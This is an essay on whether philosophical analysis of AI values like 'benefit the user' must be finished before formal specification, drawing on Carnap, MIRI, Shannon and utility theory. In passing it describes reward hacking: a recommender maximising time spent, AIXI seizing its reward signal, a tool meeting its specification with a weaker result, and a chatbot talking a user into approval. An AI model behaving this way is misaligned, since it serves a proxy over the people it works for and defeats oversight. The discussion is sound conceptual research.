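# Can the Philosophical Analysis of AI Values Be Completed Before Their Formal Specification?

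## What would it mean to finish the analysis before formalising?

Specifying AI values means stating what an artificial intelligence system should do or aim at. Part of this work is philosophical, because someone who wants a system to benefit people or treat them fairly has to say what benefit and fairness are. Part of it is mathematical, because engineers train and test systems against quantities and rules that a computer can evaluate. Some researchers hold that the philosophy should be as complete as possible before anyone writes the mathematics. Others think it can't be completed first, because trying to state a concept exactly is one of the ways people find out what the concept is. Which view is right affects whom a research group should hire, what it should work on first, and how far anyone should trust a system built to an exact statement of a vague idea.

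### Analysis and formal statement

Conceptual analysis means working out in ordinary language what a concept covers. According to PhilPapers' *Conceptual analysis*, an entry in an online index of philosophy, the ideal result is a definition whose conditions are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is knowledge: a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. Philosophers test such a definition by looking for counterexamples, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier found some. A person who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a justified true belief, yet few would say she knows the time. The definition then needs repair, and the analysis succeeds when no counterexample is left. (Rudolf Carnap's "explication", which replaces an inexact concept with an exact and more useful one, has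 a looser standard of success.)

Andrew Melnyk, in *Conceptual and Linguistic Analysis*, describes the same procedure less sympathetically. The philosopher sits in an armchair, imagines one situation after another, and asks whether the word would apply. Melnyk calls it a bad habit when philosophers expect this to produce necessary truths, though he doesn't object to imagining cases as such.

Suppose a chatbot is instructed to "benefit the user". A first analysis might be that a system benefits a user when it gives her what she asks for. But a user who asks for a fake cancer remedy doesn't benefit from getting it. A second analysis might be that a system benefits her when it leaves her better off by her own considered judgement. That handles the fake remedy, but not a system that talks her into approving of whatever it did. This process of revision uses only plain English, and it could continue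 for a long time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* describes a formal language as a recursively defined collection of strings on a fixed alphabet, which means that exact rules determine which strings belong to the language and how to build longer ones from shorter ones. A deductive system adds rules for what follows from what. A formal specification states in such a language what a system should do or aim at, for example, "For every reply x, if Medical(x) then not FalseDose(x)". The rules of logic determine what follows from this statement but not which replies count as medical, so a specification can be exact in its form and still depend on unfinished analysis.

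Even in mathematics, a formal specification can fail to capture what someone means. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool for proving inequalities. Given some hypotheses and a proposed inequality, the tool must either produce a computer-checkable proof or answer "unknown". In use, it meets this specification by producing a correct proof of a statement weaker than the one the mathematician had in mind.

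### "Benefit the user" as a function

The most common formal statement of an aim is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such a rule exists. Suppose an agent has preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. Suppose also that it can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are never circular, that small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion does not change which of the two it prefers. Then, as Levine states the theorem, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a.

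Anyone who writes "benefit the user" as a function of this kind has to make decisions they could put off when writing it in English. They have to decide what counts as an outcome, which might be the user's state at the end of a conversation, her state a year later, or the whole course of her life. They also have to decide who the user is if a child is typing on a parent's account. And the function has to rank every pair of outcomes, including pairs that a thoughtful person might decline to compare, such as one where the user is happier and one where she is better informed.

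The numbers also determine how much risk the chatbot should take. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the outcome has value 1 if she leaves well informed and 0 if she leaves misled. If the chatbot answers correctly with probability p, the expected value of answering is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The chatbot can also decline to answer, which leaves her as she was, and that outcome needs a value too. If its value is 0.9, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, whereas a value of 0.5 lowers that threshold to 50%. The principle "benefit the user" doesn't determine which value to use, but the formal specification has to include one.

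If the chatbot also serves a second user, adding up the two users' utilities requires a choice about how to scale them. Ana's preferences determine her utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, so multiplying all her utilities by ten represents the same preferences. But it changes the sum, and a chatbot that maximises the sum will now favour Ana in most conflicts. Someone has to choose the scale of one person's utilities relative to the other's, because the way the two users rank lotteries doesn't determine it.

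Engineers who train agents by trial and error mostly write a reward function instead, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. Training pushes the agent towards a high long-run sum of these numbers. The user's benefit therefore has to be scored step by step. Suppose a tutoring system gets one point for each question it answers correctly. A tutor that answers twenty questions over a term scores 20, while one that teaches the method, after which the student asks three questions and needs no more help, scores 3. The designers can give the reward at the end of term instead, but then the system gets a single signal for months of behaviour. They usually also discount later rewards, and the rate has a large effect. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a benefit a year away counts for about a fortieth of the same benefit today.

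A good specification does not guarantee a good system, because training may not instil the aim that the designers wrote down. Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward function often does not adopt that function as its own goal, particularly when conditions in use differ from those in training. A bad specification can also do harm. Levine's example is a content recommender meant to benefit its users, whose makers leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform. That time is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for benefit, and material that leaves people angry or addicted can increase it.

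Research papers also often leave values undefined. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. The 79% figure needs some caution because annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only three-quarters of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was low at 0.22. The 87% figure partly reflects the sampling, since the search started from four papers on learning from human feedback and included only work that cited them. Still, a good deal of influential formal work went ahead with very little analysis of values beforehand, though this doesn't show whether doing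 the analysis first would have worked.

### Three claims and a test

"Do the philosophy first" can mean at least two things, and people who argue about it often defend one while attacking the other. Strict separation is the claim that the analysis can be completed first and that nothing people learn while formalising will change it. On this view, the mathematician's only task is to express the analysis accurately. Loose separation is the claim that analysis should lead and formalisation follow, though formal results may reopen the analysis. The alternative to both is joint development, the claim that people must revise a concept and its formal statement together from early on, because neither is stable enough alone to guide the other.

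Levine's account of how an AI system is made fits loose separation. Its five stages are defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment, and failures in use send developers back to earlier stages. Developers define the behaviour first but expect to revise the definition.

We can distinguish the three claims by asking whether people find anything while writing the formal statement that forces a change in the analysis, and whether they could have found it without formal work. If nothing forces a change, strict separation stands. If they find something that a more patient philosopher would have found anyway, they stopped the analysis too early, and strict separation survives as an ideal, if not as a description of what people manage. If they find something that only the formal work could have shown them, strict separation is false for that concept. If this happens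 often, and early enough that the informal analysis has little support in the meantime, joint development becomes the better description.

Some of the decisions about "benefit the user" can be raised in plain English. Anyone can ask whether a child on a parent's account is the user, how much next year's benefit counts against today's, and how sure the chatbot should be before it speaks (the choice between 0.9 and 0.5). Formal work helped with these as a checklist would, by making sure none was skipped. The exchange rate between Ana and the other user is harder. People can and do worry in plain words about comparing one person's good with another's, but it takes a theorem to show that preferences over lotteries, however complete and consistent, leave exactly the zero and the unit of each person's utility scale open. Anyone whose analysis was "benefit is the satisfaction of such preferences,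 so do as much of it as possible" has to revise it.

Failures that turn up in use are weaker evidence that writing a formal definition is itself instructive. The mathematician whose tool proved the wrong inequality learned something about her definition, but only from the tool's output, after the formal statement was finished. Her case counts much more strongly against the view that a definition is safe once written.

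The phrase "could they have found it" is also a problem, because a defender of strict separation can say of any discovery that a complete analysis would have contained it. If the defender always says this, the claim becomes a definition of "complete", and nothing could count against it. It is fairer to judge by what happened. If able people worked on a concept informally for a long time and missed a point that was found soon after someone formalised the concept, the formal work deserves the credit.

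Graeme Forbes (1998), in *Logic and language*, offers a mild example from the study of "if … then" sentences. It seems clear that such a sentence is true only if the most direct way of establishing it makes real use of the "if" part. Forbes thought that familiarity with the formal literature on conditionals "may well" lead a person to reconsider this, and he called the relationship between philosophy and logic a "two-way street". But a change of mind that formal work merely encourages is compatible with loose separation.

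### Where the dispute arose

The argument about AI goes back to a small group of researchers in the early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviour is friendly, but he thought some of the disagreement was only about facts. In an imaginary country where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, both parties want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller can ignore the ideology and direct cars to whichever side is safer. He also summarised friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but said he was addressing this summary to his fellow humans, "not to a proto-AI". A human listener fills in what it leaves out. Yudkowsky did not want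 a machine bound to a fixed definition either, since a definition can outlast the intentions behind it, and he later proposed a procedure, extrapolated volition, for working out what people would want.

The publisher of that work, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which gave the question of order its best-known statement. MIRI's short essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) takes causation as its model. For centuries philosophers argued about how anyone could learn what causes what, and some of them made ideas such as counterfactual and correlation more precise. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. MIRI placed each sub-problem of Friendly AI in the same sequence of stages,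 from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. Most of the original wishes, such as that an AI should allow for moral progress, were still at the philosophical stage.

In MIRI's own examples, formalisation was a tool for doing more of the philosophy, so the stages were not strictly separate. Two groups of researchers had turned toy versions of a problem about self-modifying AI into mathematics. MIRI said they did this to gain further insight, and did not suggest that the philosophy was settled.

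Another of MIRI's examples, which it thought mostly successful, was "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who reason alike can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts betrayal. Levine explains a theorem from this line of work, by Patrick LaVictoire and five co-authors. It concerns a program, FairBot, that can read its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, informal reasoning about what they will do seems circular, because each must prove something about the other before it cooperates. Löb's theorem resolves this. It says that if a suitable formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", the system also proves S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". The system can check that, if a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate.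 So the system proves S, and both FairBots cooperate. Levine calls the result deeply surprising. The argument works without either program checking that the other is its copy, which gave anyone who thought sameness was essential to superrationality a reason to reconsider. It is difficult to see how they would have found that reason through informal reflection alone.

MIRI's essay warned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much less good at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Its example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some sophisticated thinkers had said that it solved the problem of induction. MIRI disagreed, for "relatively subtle reasons" that the essay left for another occasion, so the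 example rests on assertion. MIRI added that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AI, and borrowed Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline". The fear of leaving something out is a reason to go slowly, which conflicts with having a deadline.

Readers took up the question a year later on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk. On 13 December 2014, Rob Bensinger posted there to announce a forum for researchers on the safety of advanced AI. Some of the 72 comments discussed whether MIRI relied too heavily on mathematicians (LessWrong, 2014).

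One critic of MIRI conceded that perhaps nobody can always get the conceptual stage right the first time, but argued that one can make it a policy to get that stage as firm as possible, because quantifying an idea that does not work is wasted effort. The concession makes this a loose separation of the two stages, with a heavy emphasis on the first. The critic later granted that the complaint was about quantification and not about formalisation in general, which narrows the disagreement. Someone may welcome writing a value in logical notation while distrusting attempts to put numbers on it.

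A commenter with a background in philosophy defended MIRI and described progress as a zigzag between intuition and mathematics. In the commenter's example, Marcus Hutter turned intuitions about intelligence into AIXI, an equation for an ideally intelligent agent that builds on Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky then returned to intuition, asking whether an equation could capture intelligence while ignoring efficient search or the ability to reflect on oneself. The commenter counted this return as progress, and held that writing intuitions down formally is often a quick way to learn whether they are coherent. The commenter thought the field needed more mathematics at the time, but that the balance could shift. The critic answered that AIXI needs unlimited computing power and that the best real systems were not cut-down versions of it. That was true in 2014 and still is, and it shows a limit of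 formal work, since a researcher can learn a great deal about an equation that describes the wrong thing.

A third participant argued for the reverse order, in which conceptual understanding comes from formal understanding. On this view, one grasps a concept only after setting out the mathematics without errors and working with it carefully. The participant compared analysis without this formal work to theories of truth before mathematical logic and to talk of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. The phlogiston comparison fits poorly because chemists abandoned the idea largely as a result of careful weighing and experiment. The case shows that armchair analysis can fail, but not that formal work is the cure. Someone objected more generally in reply that a person needs some conceptual understanding to tell whether a formal investigation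 is worth starting.

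## Why might the philosophy have to come first?

The case for putting the philosophy first rests on four premises. People can judge a formal statement only against a concept they already grasp. Exact work on the wrong concept is wasted. A formula written too early draws attention away from the idea it was meant to capture. And engineers should settle a specification before they build anything on it. All four sound reasonable, but they don't establish whether the analysis must be finished before specification begins, as strict separation requires, or only started by then, as loose separation allows.

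### Something to judge the formula by

Suppose an engineer proposes to measure benefit to a user by the rating she gives at the end of a conversation. To judge this proposal, we need an idea of benefit that is independent of it. If a user gives a top rating for a fake cancer remedy, we can recognize this as a counterexample only if we already know that she has not benefited. Without that knowledge, the engineer could check that the software averages the ratings correctly, but not whether the average measures benefit.

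Logicians have sometimes stated what a formal definition must achieve before writing the definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Alfred Tarski condensed his criteria for a definition of truth into a condition he called convention T. Roughly, an adequate definition has to imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Tarski could state this condition without a theory of truth, and anybody could then check whether his formal definition met it. The notion of one statement following from others has caused more trouble. In 1990 the philosopher John Etchemendy argued that Tarski's formal account of it missed the intuitive notion, but he did not say exactly what that notion was, which made the resulting debate hard to settle.

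Alignment researchers often give their readers no such test. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of natural language processing research, for papers published between 2022 and early August 2025. They used keyword searches, topic filters and three annotators who read titles and abstracts to narrow 37,260 entries to 281 papers on the social side of alignment. They distinguish the behaviour researchers want from a system, such as avoiding toxic language, from the normative concept that makes it desirable, such as a value or a moral judgement. Working only from titles and abstracts, the annotators found the desired behaviour itself unclear in 69 of the 281 papers, about a quarter, though some of those papers may be clearer in the full text.

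For the normative concept, Dönmez and Falenska give lists of papers that invoke values, morals or culture, without adding up the totals. The lists contain 34 papers that define the concept loosely, 24 that ground it in a well-known theory, and 8 that define it for one method or setting. On this count about half of the 66 papers lack a clear concept to judge their measurements by. (The figure of 79% that Smart and colleagues found for missing definitions came from an older and differently chosen set of papers, so the two results do not show a trend.)

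Even the 24 papers that use a theory fall well short of a complete analysis. Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, for example, gives researchers a questionnaire and a way to compare a model's answers with people's. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that such frameworks can clarify how to define and measure values, but not which values should govern a system.

### Carnap's two steps

In 1950, Carnap gave the standard account of how to get from an inexact concept to an exact one, a procedure he called "explication". Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the procedure into two phases. In the first, people clarify which concept they mean. They pick one meaning if the word is ambiguous, and they describe cases where the concept clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. They do this informally, since they have no exact version of the concept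 yet. Someone explicating "true", for instance, can set aside the sense it has in "a true democracy" and mention "accurate" as a near synonym. In the second phase, they propose a new concept with explicit rules for its use.

Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It has to be more exact than the old concept and similar enough to replace it in most of the relevant uses. It should be fruitful, by which Carnap meant that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. Simplicity decides between proposals that do about equally well on the other criteria. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales, with one that excludes them. They gave up some similarity because they could make far more true generalizations about the new group.

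The exact concept need not be mathematical, as the definition of a planet shows. Astronomers had recognised nine planets without a binding definition, but then they discovered other bodies orbiting the Sun that resembled the nine. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The astronomers had started with only a list of examples and a practical problem, which is much less than a finished analysis, and their definition kept eight of the nine examples and excluded Pluto.

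Reclassifying Pluto did no harm, but a definition that counted the fake cancer remedy as a benefit would be bad even if researchers could state many laws with it. People who explicate a value therefore have reason to give similarity more weight than Carnap did, and to do more of the informal clarification beforehand. They can't give similarity all the weight, because moral concepts sometimes need to change. Brun gives the example of Peter Singer, who argues for extending the traditional notion of moral standing to animals. Brun also thinks that a theory with fairly vague concepts may sometimes do better than its exact rivals, and he refers to the debate about Amartya Sen's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

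The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in 1963. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that anyone who answers a question about an everyday concept by laying down rules for a scientific one has changed the subject. A second objection is that showing that the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one requires relating the two. This seems to take an exact grasp of the old concept, and anyone who had that would not need a new one. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because comparing two things takes less than an exact grasp of either. For example, most people can see that a portrait is a poor likeness of a friend, though they could not draw the friend's face.

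Philosophers have since described a related difficulty as the "paradox of adequate formalization". A formal statement has to match the informal concept, or it describes something else. But it can lead to discoveries only if it reveals something people did not see in the informal concept, and for that the two have to differ. In Carnap's terms, similarity conflicts with fruitfulness. "Trade-off" may be a better word than "paradox", since a formal statement can have some of each. The conflict is a problem for people who hope to learn something from the formal work. A defender of strict separation can accept it, because a perfect match is ideal if the formal statement's only purpose is to let a computer evaluate what people have already worked out.

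Carnap describes his method as a sequence of steps, but Brun points out that people who practise it go back and forth between them. While introducing the exact concept, they may discover that the old one was still ambiguous, or that no exact concept can meet all their conditions. This happened to Carnap himself in 1953, when he and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wanted a measure of how much information a statement carries. One plausible condition was that two statements together carry the sum of their separate amounts if and only if they have no factual consequence in common. Another was that the amounts add up for independent basic statements, such as "the first coin landed heads" and "the second coin landed heads". But both of these statements imply that at least one coin landed heads, so under the first condition their amounts can't add up, which contradicts the second condition.

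Bar-Hillel and Carnap concluded that they needed two measures of the amount of information in a statement. If p is the statement's probability, one measure is 1 − p, which gives 0.5 for each coin and 0.75 for the pair. The other is −log₂ p, which gives 1 for each coin and 2 for the pair. Trying to measure "amount of information" showed that the term was ambiguous. So even a well-clarified concept may have several adequate exact versions, and Brun (2026) discusses ways in which explication can lead to this kind of pluralism. If "benefit" turns out to have two, the people who build the system will have to choose between them, and further informal analysis may not tell them which.

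### Exact work on the wrong concept

A small calculation is the easiest way to assess the worry about wasted effort, which a critic of MIRI raised in the 2014 exchange. Suppose a firm decides each morning whether to sell, hold or buy a certain share, and wants to keep the decision secret. Let X be −1 for selling, 0 for holding and 1 for buying, with equal chances. A rival can see only whether the firm's trading desk is busy or idle. Let Y be 1 if the desk is busy and 0 if idle, so that Y = X².

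An engineer who has to certify that the desk gives nothing away might define "gives nothing away" as "has zero correlation with the secret". The desk would pass that test, even though the rival knows for certain that the firm is holding on every day when the desk is idle. The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is the average of XY minus the average of X times the average of Y. Here XY equals X³, which is the same as X for these three values, so XY and X both average 0 and the covariance is 0.

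Claude Shannon's mutual information gives a better answer. It measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. Before looking at the desk, the rival faces three equally likely possibilities, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If the desk is idle, which happens a third of the time, no uncertainty remains. If it is busy, the firm may be selling or buying, so one bit remains. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.92 bits, which is more than half of the initial uncertainty.

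The engineer's arithmetic was correct, and there was some reason to choose correlation. Its square is 0 when two quantities are independent and 1 when they are identical, as one would want from a measure of information. But many other formulas have these two properties, including the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y, which is about 0.07 for the trading desk instead of 0. The two properties don't favour either formula, so an engineer who picks one of them has made an ad hoc choice and has little reason to expect it to work in untested cases. Shannon had a much more specific reason for his choice. His measure is the average number of bits a sender saves, over a long series of messages, when the receiver already knows Y, and only one formula fits that description.

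This supports the premise up to a point. The engineer could have avoided the mistake by asking what a rival might learn from the desk, which requires no mathematics. But mutual information does not fit the ordinary idea of information perfectly either. Suppose N is a secret random 200-bit number. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. If someone publishes the 256-bit hashes of N and of N + 1, the two strings have about 200 bits of mutual information, because somebody with unlimited computing power could try every possible N until one produced the first string, and then calculate the second. To anyone with a real computer, the two strings will look unrelated.

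The number of bits a fact provides can also fail to match how useful it is. Learning that a number between 1 and 10 is odd provides one bit, and so does learning that it is above 5. But a carpenter who has to cut a plank to roughly that many feet can use only the second fact.

So Shannon's measure is also wrong as a general account of information, but the work on it was still useful. For keeping secrets, it errs in a safe direction. It can overstate what a real opponent can find out, but if it is zero, no opponent can learn anything. Correlation errs in the dangerous direction. Exact work on an imperfect concept can be worth having when people know which way the concept errs. Many proxies for value err in the dangerous direction, as time spent on a platform does when it is used to measure benefit.

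### The pull of an early formula

Researchers may also become attached to a formal definition and stop asking whether it captures the concept. They can prove results about it and extend it to new cases without looking at the concept again. They may start to judge definitions as mathematicians do, and prefer an elegant definition of benefit that leaves out something important to a clumsy one that includes it.

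In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, the alignment researcher adamShimi (2021) rejected MIRI's sequence of philosophy, mathematics and engineering partly for this reason. He wrote in a comment under the essay that formalisations "seem so much more serious and research-like" than the vague intuitions behind them. In his view, "deconfusion" is what matters, which means getting clear about something that people had been confused about. He thought that informal deconfusion often helps far more than formal work, and that almost nobody in the field still hoped to formalise all of philosophy and then build an AI from the result.

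Bensinger, replying to adamShimi on MIRI's behalf, denied that MIRI had ever wanted to do that. He said its researchers had tried to sketch how one might align an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. They immediately ran into puzzles about self-reference and about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and they worked on these in the hope of getting back to the sketch. If so, an early attempt at exactness revealed problems that people had overlooked. But this is MIRI's own account of its work, and the puzzles concerned reasoning and decision-making more than values.

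It sometimes helps that a formula narrows people's attention. The Goldberg Rule classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their answers to a personality questionnaire. It is right about 70% of the time, while expert clinicians are right 55% to 67% of the time. One likely reason is that the rule ignores things that shouldn't influence clinicians but do, such as the diagnosis they gave another patient on the same day. But researchers could measure the rule's accuracy because they had diagnoses to compare its answers with. Nobody has a list of correct answers for benefit, so a team that stops consulting its informal idea of benefit loses its main check on the formula.

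One proposal for avoiding a premature formula is to add a stage between ordinary prose and formal specification, in which researchers write an idea down as S-expressions. These are nested lists in brackets, familiar from the programming language Lisp. A first attempt at benefit might look like this:

(benefit (user) (parts (satisfied) (well-informed) (satisfied-on-reflection)))

The layout exposes a mistake that a paragraph of prose might hide. Being satisfied on reflection is one way of being satisfied, so it belongs under that heading, not beside it. The layout also shows that "well-informed" is still undefined, and a short program could list every such gap in a much longer structure. S-expressions have exact rules for what is well formed but none for what follows from them, so they have only half of what makes a language formal. Researchers can therefore put off deciding what their terms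 mean, but they can't derive a contradiction or a number from what they have written. Derivations of that sort exposed the ambiguity in "amount of information". An indented outline in English would probably have shown the same two problems in the analysis of benefit.

### Settling the specification before building

Builders have good reason to want a fixed specification. Changing one definition can require changes to every part of a system that depends on it, and the number of those parts grows as the system is built. Software is a good place to test how much this matters, because programmers routinely work from specifications.

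Suppose a hospital wants an app that reminds patients to take their pills. The team specifies in advance that the app must send a reminder at each prescribed time and record each dose as taken or missed. The programmers then realise that a phone can detect only that someone has tapped a button, not whether anyone has swallowed a pill. The team has to replace "taken" with "reported as taken" and decide how far doctors should rely on the reports. Later the programmers notice that a phone that has had no signal all day will deliver the morning and evening reminders together, and that a patient who obeys both will take a double dose. The team adds a rule that the app must delete out-of-date reminders.

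Both problems come from facts about phones, so thinking harder about what reminding is would not have revealed them. A careful analyst might have foreseen them, but people often learn such facts by trying to build something. The designers of an AI system are in a similar position when they find that their training process can measure a user's approval but not her welfare. Levine's five stages allow them to go back and revise the definition. But the hospital did have to know from the beginning that its purpose was for patients to take their medicine safely. Because the team knew this, it could recognise the double dose as a fault even though the app had followed the specification.

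The premise is more convincing where people can't undo the damage. The hospital can update its app overnight, whereas MIRI worried about a self-improving AI whose makers might get no second chance. It makes sense to settle the specification of such a system before anybody switches it on, but not necessarily before anybody builds anything, because small, contained versions are one of the best ways to find out what a specification leaves out.

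### Some prior grasp or a complete analysis?

In a few cases people need very little analysis before they write the formula. Mathematicians use the ordered pair (x, y) to keep track of two things and which of them comes first. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, W. V. O. Quine took it as a model of explication because a definition of the ordered pair has to meet just one condition: (x, y) and (z, w) are the same pair only if x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski met it using sets, which have no order of their own, by defining (x, y) as {{x}, {x, y}}. If x and y differ, x is the one that appears alone in a set, so it comes first. If they are the same, the definition reduces to {{x}}, so x is both first and second. Nobody had to say what an ordered pair really is, and mathematicians do not mind that the definition makes {x} a member of the pair (x, y).

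"Benefit" is harder, since no single condition captures everything people want from the concept. It also depends on other concepts. Brun notes that explicating one concept usually leads to explicating others, as when the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains blame in terms of being blameworthy, which he then has to explain too. An analysis of benefit would soon involve harm and consent, so completing it before formal specification would mean completing a good part of ethics.

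The premises do not show that the philosophy must be finished first. To judge a formula for benefit, a team needs a stock of clear cases and a statement of what the concept is for, and these would usually be enough to keep it from working for years on a hopeless formula. To avoid becoming absorbed in the mathematics, people need to keep returning to the informal concept during the formal work. That is a reason to continue the philosophy alongside the mathematics, which fits loose separation or joint development better than strict separation.

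A complete analysis is necessary only if nobody can correct the formal statement later, as MIRI feared. But the people responsible would then also need to know that their analysis was complete. Bar-Hillel and Carnap could easily have thought they had finished clarifying "amount of information" until they tried to write down a measure.

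## Does writing the formal statement change the concept?

Bar-Hillel and Carnap discovered that "amount of information" was ambiguous by trying to write down a measure of it. Some AI safety researchers think that discoveries about concepts often happen this way. Their favourite examples come from computer science, where people who can't write a program often turn out not to understand the problem. If they are right, anyone who waits for a complete analysis before formalising gives up one of the better ways to produce it.

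### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He concluded, correctly, that it had a person hidden inside. One of his arguments was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent may do anything.

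A fixed rule can choose a chess move even though, as Poe said, the position doesn't dictate one. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes such a rule. The procedure lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on until every possible game has ended, as each must, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. Each final position gets the value +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. The procedure then works backwards, giving each position with White to move the highest value that White can reach from it, and each position with Black to move the lowest value that Black can reach. A machine that always moves to the best available value never throws away a win or a draw.

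Nobody could run this program. Shannon estimated that a player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one possibility per microsecond would need well over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon therefore spent most of the paper on rough substitutes, such as counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, with the help of several new ideas.

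The essay *Unbounded analysis* recommends Shannon's approach to problems about AI, in which researchers ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power. Those who can't say are confused about what the work consists of, and a faster computer won't help. The essay imagines a philosopher who explains good chess in terms of the "ideal goodness" of each move, and who gives this quantity a symbol so that the theory looks formal. He starts to write a program, using random numbers as a placeholder for goodness. He finishes the code that draws the board and accepts moves, but when he reaches the code that has to calculate goodness, he has nothing to write.

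Shannon's procedure also separates two meanings of "a good position". Players normally think that being a queen ahead is better than being a pawn ahead. But if White can force a win from both positions, both have the value +1, and neither is better. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who look at the board and agree on the result before anyone moves. When ordinary players call one winning position better than another, they mean roughly that a fallible person could win from it more easily. A thoughtful player could have drawn this distinction without any mathematics, but it is hard to miss once the only values are +1, 0 and −1.

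MIRI applied the same method to an AI's goals. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The analysis of "diamond" looks complete. The best general recipe that MIRI knew of relies on Solomonoff induction, so the AI's hypotheses are programs that could have produced its observations. This works if the AI receives a score from its environment, because it only has to predict which actions raise the score. But nothing in those programs is labeled "carbon". To make diamond, the AI needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world is and how it changes, in which it can find the carbon atoms. It also has to keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI did not know how to write an AI that could do this, however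 large the computer. Trying to use the definition of diamond did not change it, but exposed a second problem, about how a goal refers to things in the world.

*Unbounded analysis* describes several pitfalls of the method. Since nobody can run the program, some mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers may also simplify away the confusing part of the problem. For example, they might ask how an AI could build a successor that keeps its goals, and assume that the AI can simulate the successor exactly. This makes the problem easy, but only because the AI is now larger than its successor. The interesting question was how it could trust a successor whose exact actions it can't predict. Or they may hide what they don't understand in an extra term. A theorist with a good formula for an agent that cannot damage itself might add a term for "the expected utility of everything that affects the agent's own hardware",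 without saying how to calculate it. A utility function for a chatbot with a term for "everything else the user cares about" would have the same fault. One warning sign, according to the essay, is that the paper was easy to write.

An exact statement also makes criticism harder to evade. Someone who has written only "benefit the user" can always reply that they meant something different. Nobody could give that reply when people pointed out that Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would try to seize control of its own reward signal, because AIXI is defined exactly.

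### Alice, Bob and an apple

John Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, argues that formal work should produce "True Names", his term for formulations that keep working under heavy optimisation. He starts from Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. In his example, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes produces tiny, useless ones, and when it is rewarded for total weight instead, it produces nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth rejects the common conclusion that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail. His counterexample is mutual information, which replaced correlation as a test for leaked secrets. To recognise a True Name, researchers have to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

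When a reader asked why someone looking for the True Name of human values would end up studying world models and abstraction, Wentworth first gave an example from physics. Someone looking for an exact notion of force in 1665 would also have needed an exact notion of acceleration, because the main reason to trust our definition of force is that force equals mass times acceleration. If he is right, people can't always perfect one concept before moving on to the next.

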